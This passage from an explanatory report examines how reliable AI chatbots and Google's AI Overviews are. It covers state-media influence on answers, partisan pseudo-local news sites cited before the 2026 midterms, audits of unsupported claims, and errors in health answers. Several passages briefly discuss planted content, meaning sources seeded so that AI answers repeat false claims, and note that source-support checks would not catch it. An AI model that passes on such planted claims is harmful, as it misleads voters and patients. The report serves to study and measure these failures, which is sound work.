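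The original tests date from 2023 and 2024. Messing, one of the researchers, reports that the results held when the team repeated the work with current models, and that the correlation between press freedom and pro-government answers was −0.89 across 38 countries. This correlation is very strong, but countries with little press freedom also differ from others in many ways. English answers are the baseline, so some of the gap could arise because English-language sources are unusually critical of these governments.

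ISD found that language made little difference, but this doesn't contradict the *Nature* study by Waight and colleagues. ISD translated its questions into Western European languages and counted citations, whereas the *Nature* study compared the tone of answers in languages whose media a government controls. NPR asked its questions only in English, so its encouraging result may not apply to questions about Chinese politics asked in Chinese.

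Governments published the state articles in this study mainly to influence their own citizens, so the articles don't count as planted content. The researchers have no evidence that governments also meant them to influence language models, though they expect some governments to try. An answer can also favor a government by leaving out criticism, without saying anything false, so a test like NPR's could miss it.

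### Partisan websites that look like local news

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, NewsGuard tested whether chatbots cite websites that look like local newspapers but belong to political networks. Its analysts published the results in Politico on 25 September. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), the analysts asked seven chatbots election questions involving six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites and collected 168 answers. At least one of these sites appeared in 48.2% of the answers.

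| Chatbot | Answers that cited a partisan site |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 70.8% |
| Copilot | 54.2% |
| Perplexity | 54.2% |
| Claude | 50.0% |
| Gemini | 41.7% |
| Meta AI | 37.5% |
| Grok | 29.2% |

Each chatbot's percentage is based on 24 answers, so ChatGPT cited a partisan site in 17 of them and Grok in seven. The margin of error for each chatbot is around 20 points, which makes most of the ranking unreliable.

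A more robust finding is that only one of the 168 answers identified a cited site as partisan. Readers couldn't have told from the names alone. Two of the new publications covering Alaska's Senate race were The Alaska Independent, which belongs to American Independent Media, and The Alaska Navigator, which belongs to the Republican-aligned group One Nation. The first is easy to confuse with the Juneau Independent, an unrelated local news organization that reported who was behind both. In 7.7% of the answers in the audit, a partisan site was the only source the chatbot named in its text.

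Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. The progressive networks had published much more during the period, so the difference doesn't show that the chatbots favored the left. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest here because it sells a browser extension that displays its source ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini.

NewsGuard built its questions around these 12 sites, so the 48.2% rate does not apply to election questions in general. States United, an organization that works on US elections, examined nearly 1,000 AI answers to questions about voting and candidates in six states and found that Wikipedia was the main source for questions about candidates.

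An assistant can also cite a partisan site without saying anything false. For example, it can accurately quote a campaign-funded site that correctly reports how a senator voted. The reader may still get a slanted picture, because the site chooses which votes to report. NewsGuard's audit measured the citations and the missing labels, but not how often the answers were wrong or whether they changed anyone's vote.

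Studies that did check accuracy found many errors. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a test in which Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. Forum AI also reported that 90% of the election answers failed on "accuracy, bias, or source selection", but that figure is much harder to interpret because it counts bias and poor sources as well as false statements.

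A chatbot can mislead voters without drawing on a partisan source. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, found that chatbots got voting facts wrong and recommended candidates. An official page usually has the correct answer to a question about how to vote, but the assistants often didn't send people there. In the States United study, ChatGPT mentioned the state's election website in 39.4% of responses and Google's AI in 55.6%.

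## Errors and unsupported claims in Google's AI Overviews

People who search Google may get an AI Overview whether they want one or not. Three studies from 2026 tested Overviews with trending searches, trivia questions and health questions, rather than starting from known false claims. They show how often Overviews go wrong without any known interference, and how much the links under an answer help readers notice. None of the studies looked for planted content.

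### How often an Overview appears

Between 13 March and 21 April 2026, Xu and colleagues at Washington University in St. Louis ran 55,393 trending searches and got an AI Overview for 7,583 of them (13.7%). The rate was 64.7% for searches phrased as questions. Just over half of the searches were about sports, and 9.8% of those returned an Overview, compared with 26.6% for health and 46.1% for hobbies and leisure.

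Other samples give very different rates for how often AI Overviews appear. Pew Research Center found an AI summary on 18% of people's real searches in March 2025. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, used 11,372 queries from existing collections, about two-thirds of them questions, and got Overviews for 67% of their US searches in 2025. Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026) gives July 2026 estimates of about 43% from Similarweb and 48% from Semrush, two web-analytics companies. The highest of these rates is 86.7%, which Peec AI's *How often Google AI Overviews appears* reports for 500,000 prompts in April 2026.

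Much of this spread comes from the choice of searches. Pew Research Center found AI summaries on 8% of searches with one or two words and 53% of those with ten or more. According to figures from the analytics firm Newzdash, reported in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Show Less Often For Breaking News* (2026), Overviews appeared on about 60% of health searches but only 5% of breaking-news searches. Trending searches are often short and about news or sport, so the 13.7% figure probably understates how often Overviews appear across all Google searches.

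Google has also been showing Overviews more often. Aral and colleagues ran identical queries in 2024 and 2025, and the US rate rose from 42% to 67%. Pew's 18% is therefore probably out of date, although it comes from the most realistic sample.

### Splitting answers into 98,020 claims

Google says that because AI Overviews draw on search results, they generally don't invent things the way other AI products might. Xu and colleagues tested this by comparing the Overviews with the pages cited in them.

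First, a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, split each Overview into single claims that make sense on their own. For example, a sentence saying that the American football draft will be on ABC and the NFL Network becomes two claims, each naming the event in full. The same model then used the text of every page the Overview cited to give each claim one of five labels. The researchers could check 7,491 Overviews this way, with about 13 claims each.

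| Label | What the cited pages contain | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Direct support | 84.6% |
| Vague | Support in broader or less precise terms | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | Statements that conflict with each other | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A statement that contradicts the claim | 2.7% |
| Omitted | Nothing about the claim | 7.0% |

The last three labels make up the 11.0% of claims that the researchers count as unsupported. About 4.1% of all claims conflicted with at least one cited page, and the cited pages did not address another 7.0%. One Overview described Artemis II as a mission that orbits the Moon, but according to its source, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. Another listed Coachella tickets as available on AXS, a ticketing website that none of its sources mentioned. That claim may well be true, but a reader couldn't have confirmed it from the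 links.

The unsupported claims were concentrated in some Overviews. About 42% of Overviews had no unsupported claims. If each claim independently had an 11% chance of being unsupported, an Overview with 13 claims would have only a 22% chance of having none. In 2.7% of Overviews, fewer than half of the claims were supported.

### How far to trust the automatic checking

Two people reviewed both steps. They read 1,379 claims from 100 Overviews and found 24 (1.7%) that the model had worded badly, for instance by not making clear what a pronoun referred to. The model invented no claims, but it missed 273 facts, about a sixth of those in the Overviews, and we don't know whether these were better or worse supported than the rest.

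For the second step, the reviewers checked 20 verdicts for each label and agreed with 98 of the 100. Both errors favored the Overview, and the reviewers confirmed all 60 verdicts of "ambiguous", "incorrect" or "omitted". This is a good result, but the sample is small. Even with no errors in 20 verdicts, the error rate for each of those three labels could be as high as 15% under the 3/n rule. The "clear" label, which covers most of the claims, had one error in 20. If 5% of "clear" verdicts were wrong and half of those were for unsupported claims, the overall rate of unsupported claims would rise by about two percentage points.

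Missing pages are a bigger problem, and they bias the estimate upward instead. The researchers did not collect text from social media and video sites such as Facebook and YouTube, which supplied 14.2% of the cited links. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the Overviews that cited them, the unsupported rate would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%.

Weather answers also distorted the results. Forecasts had often changed by the time the researchers collected the pages, so the model marked accurate temperatures as unsupported. Only 48% of claims in the climate category, which is mostly weather searches, had support. A range of about 5% to 13% therefore seems reasonable for trending searches.

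### A supported claim can still be false

Planted claims can pass this kind of check. The invented hot-dog championship would get a "clear" label because the article did name the winner.

Xu and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.045 between the credibility of an Overview's sources and how well those sources support its claims, so credibility accounts for roughly 0.2% of the variation in support. Support depends on how closely the model follows the publishers Google chooses, whether or not they are credible. For example, a model can add an invented detail to a Reuters story or copy a scam site accurately.

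Better sources would still help, since a claim copied accurately from a careful publisher is more likely to be true. But they wouldn't stop the model from adding claims that its sources don't contain.

### Do Overviews cite better or worse sources than ordinary search?

Aral and colleagues concluded that AI Overviews cite more low-credibility sources than ordinary search results include, but Xu and colleagues found that the sources cited in Overviews were more credible on average than those on the whole first page of results.

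The two teams measured credibility differently. Aral and colleagues used Media Bias/Fact Check, which sorts news sources into high, medium and low credibility, and they counted medium as low. Its ratings covered only 18.7% of the domains in Overviews and 20.8% of those in ordinary results. Xu and colleagues used a continuous score from 0 to 1 that combines several sets of ratings. Reuters scores 1.000, the New York Times 0.859 and Facebook 0.407. Scores were available for about 60% of the links in Overviews.

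The choice of measure can't fully explain the disagreement, though. When Xu and colleagues switched to Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings for factual reporting, Overviews still scored higher. A score based on which news sites link to each other showed no clear difference. The choice of searches probably matters too, because half of the ordinary results for trending searches came from social media and video sites, which lowered the average that Overviews were compared with.

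It also matters how far down the page a reader goes. Xu and colleagues compared the scores search by search:

| Ordinary results included | Overview sources | Ordinary results | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First link | 0.740 | 0.777 | −0.037 |
| First three | 0.736 | 0.753 | −0.017 |
| First five | 0.734 | 0.740 | −0.006 |
| First ten | 0.730 | 0.696 | +0.034 |
| Whole first page | 0.728 | 0.618 | +0.110 |

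(The Overview score changes slightly between rows because not every search had rated links for each comparison.)

Overviews therefore do better than the page as a whole but slightly worse than the first few links, which people are most likely to read. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), a study of health searches, fits this pattern. It compared Overviews' sources with the top five ordinary results and found that they scored slightly lower on four of six credibility criteria. Overviews relied more on commercial health publishers such as WebMD and less on academic and government websites.

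### Oumi's test for the New York Times

The New York Times asked Oumi, a startup that makes tools for building AI models, to test whether Overviews answer questions correctly. The test had two rounds of 4,326 searches each, using questions from SimpleQA, an OpenAI benchmark of short factual questions with known answers. The newspaper's article, which the Miami Herald republished as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, reports that Overviews were correct 85% of the time in October 2025, with Gemini 2, and 91% in February 2026, after Google had switched to Gemini 3.

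Some errors occurred even though Google had found the right page. One Overview linked to the Classical Music Hall of Fame's website, which lists the cellist Yo-Yo Ma as a member, but said there was no record of his induction. Another gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, when the correct year was 1986. Its links led to a Facebook post without the date, an imprecise travel blog and a Wikipedia page that gave both years.

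A "correct" Overview could still contain errors, because Oumi graded only the fact that the question asked for. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* mentions one that gave the right age at death for the baseball player Dick Drago but the wrong date of death.

The newspaper also reported that correct answers had become harder to verify. The share whose links did not fully support them rose from 37% to 56%. Webb (2026), in *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, gives the underlying figures, which are slightly different. The comparison covers only 158 questions, and the percentages are shares of all Overviews, not just correct ones. Overviews answered 89% of these questions correctly in October and 94% in February, so the shares among correct answers are

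October: 37 / 89 = 42%

February: 56 / 94 = 60%.

The rise is still about 18 percentage points, with a margin of error of roughly 11 points if we treat the two rounds as independent samples. Verifiability probably got worse for questions like these, though it is hard to say by how much. In a larger February sample of 1,609 questions, 57% of the correct Overviews had at least one unsupported claim.

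Oumi's standard was also stricter than Washington University's. Many of Google's links point to a particular passage, and Oumi's software compared claims with that passage, not the whole page. This may partly explain why it found no support for 33% of claims, three times the rate for trending searches. Some of the increase since October could also come from a change in which passages Google highlights. Oumi's staff checked the software's judgments by hand on a sample of only 25 accurate Overviews.

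Google spokesperson Ned Adriance said the study had "serious holes". He objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and doesn't reflect what people search for. Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA are within about three percentage points of their scores on the corrected version that Google prefers. A three-point difference is small relative to a score of 91%, but it would be a third of the 9% error rate.

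Google's other objection is stronger. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* explains that SimpleQA contains only questions that at least one AI model got wrong during screening. Such hard questions should produce a higher error rate than everyday searches. On the other hand, every question has one short, settled answer, which many real questions lack. The Decoder also notes that the study did not compare AI Overviews with ordinary search, so we don't know how many users would have found the right answer from the links alone.

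### From an error rate to "tens of millions"

The New York Times combined the 9% error rate with Google's five trillion searches a year and concluded that Overviews give tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. Five trillion searches a year is about 571 million an hour, and 9% of that is about 51 million. TechSpot gives 57 million, which is what we get by rounding the error rate up to 10%.

Both figures assume that every search produces an Overview. The calculation should be

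wrong answers = searches × share with an Overview × share of Overviews that are wrong.

With the 13.7% appearance rate for trending searches, the estimate is 571 million × 0.137 × 0.09, or about 7 million an hour. The table shows the result for several appearance rates. The last column uses an illustrative error rate of 3%, in case everyday questions are easier than SimpleQA.

| Basis for the appearance rate | Share of searches | Wrong answers an hour at 9% | Wrong answers an hour at 3% |
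|---|---|---|---|
| Assume every search has an Overview | 100% | 51 million | 17 million |
| Trending searches, spring 2026 | 13.7% | 7 million | 2 million |
| Real searches, March 2025 | 18% | 9 million | 3 million |
| Similarweb, July 2026 | 43% | 22 million | 7 million |
| Semrush, July 2026 | 48% | 25 million | 8 million |

Chandler (2026), in *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*, puts the number of inaccurate answers at up to 225 billion a year, or about 26 million an hour. That matches a 9% error rate if half of all searches produce an Overview.

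So "tens of millions" could be right only if Overviews now appear on nearly half of all searches and are wrong about as often as they were on SimpleQA. The second condition is doubtful. A reliable total would need both rates from the same representative sample of searches, because the searches that produce Overviews may be easier or harder than the rest, and an easy query that millions of people type affects the total far more than an obscure one. Even a 1% error rate would mean about 2.5 million wrong answers an hour at Similarweb's appearance rate.

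The total also counts all errors equally. A wrong opening year for a museum won't harm most people, but a wrong answer about medicine can be dangerous.

### Errors in health answers

Aral and colleagues describe a case, published by University of Washington researchers in 2024, in which Google's AI results said that women who had an abortion were four times more likely to develop an infection. The study the results referred to had found the higher risk in women who did *not* have one. The Guardian later reported misleading health advice in Overviews, in an article that Oumi lists alongside its own study. According to a summary on the AI-written news site The Slop, misleading information about liver blood tests could have led patients to skip follow-up care, and Google removed the Overviews after the newspaper contacted it.

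Google has also become more willing to answer some medical questions. Aral and colleagues got an Overview for 1% of Covid searches in 2024 and 66% in 2025. They link the increase to the new US administration and its position on Covid misinformation. The general growth in Overviews is too small to explain the increase, so Google probably made a deliberate change, but the political explanation is a guess. Overviews about Covid showed references only half the time, compared with 92% on other subjects.

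The study by Agnoli and colleagues at Northwestern University gives the best idea of how common health errors are in AI Overviews. Between 16 and 18 September 2026, they searched Google for 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations, and got Overviews for 96.4%. Physicians had written marking criteria for each question, including specific mistakes to avoid, and GPT-4.1 graded the Overviews against these criteria. In a sample of graded examples, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians slightly more often than the physicians agreed with each other.

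For 2,065 of the Overviews, the physicians' criteria included at least one inaccurate or potentially harmful claim to avoid, such as advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. About 22.2% of these Overviews made such a claim. This isn't an error rate for health searches in general, because it covers only questions where physicians had a particular mistake in mind. Of the 861 Overviews given a more general check for factual errors, 93.4% passed. That check was too lenient, since 28% of the Overviews that passed it still made a claim the physicians had warned against.

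More often, the Overviews left out information. They earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness, and most of the lost accuracy points were also for missing content. The completeness score is somewhat harsh because the physicians designed the scoring criteria for chatbot answers, which tend to be longer than Overviews. In emergencies, 94.9% of Overviews recommended care with appropriate urgency, but about 21 of 413 did not.

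An earlier audit of baby-care and pregnancy questions, cited by Agnoli and colleagues, found that the vast majority of Overviews lacked basic medical safeguards. A test that only compares an Overview's claims with its sources would not detect such omissions.

The two university studies' results differ sharply on how well sources support health answers. Xu and colleagues found that sources supported 94.8% of health claims, the highest rate of any subject. Agnoli and colleagues estimated that sources supported 56.7% of statements with a citation (95% interval, 45% to 69%). They also found that 20.8% of all statements were factual claims with no citation.

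Differences in the questions explain at least some of the gap. The first figure comes from only 74 Overviews for trending searches, while HealthBench questions are often long and complicated. Agnoli and colleagues also used different software, a public version of Oumi's claim checker. It had been stricter than human reviewers, so they adjusted their estimate upwards from 47.1%.

The study found almost no correlation (0.01) between the proportion of an Overview's statements that were supported and its combined score for accuracy and completeness. Overviews without citations scored about as well as those with them, 40.4% compared with 39.2%. A patient who checks the links can find out where a statement came from, but an Overview with well-supported statements was no more likely to satisfy a physician.

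Gemini may be writing these answers mostly from its training and adding links that seem to match, or the cited pages themselves may be incomplete or out of date. Agnoli and colleagues note that comparing Gemini's answers with and without search would help tell these explanations apart. If search barely changed the answers, a planted health page would probably have little effect on what patients read in Overviews, even when they linked to it.
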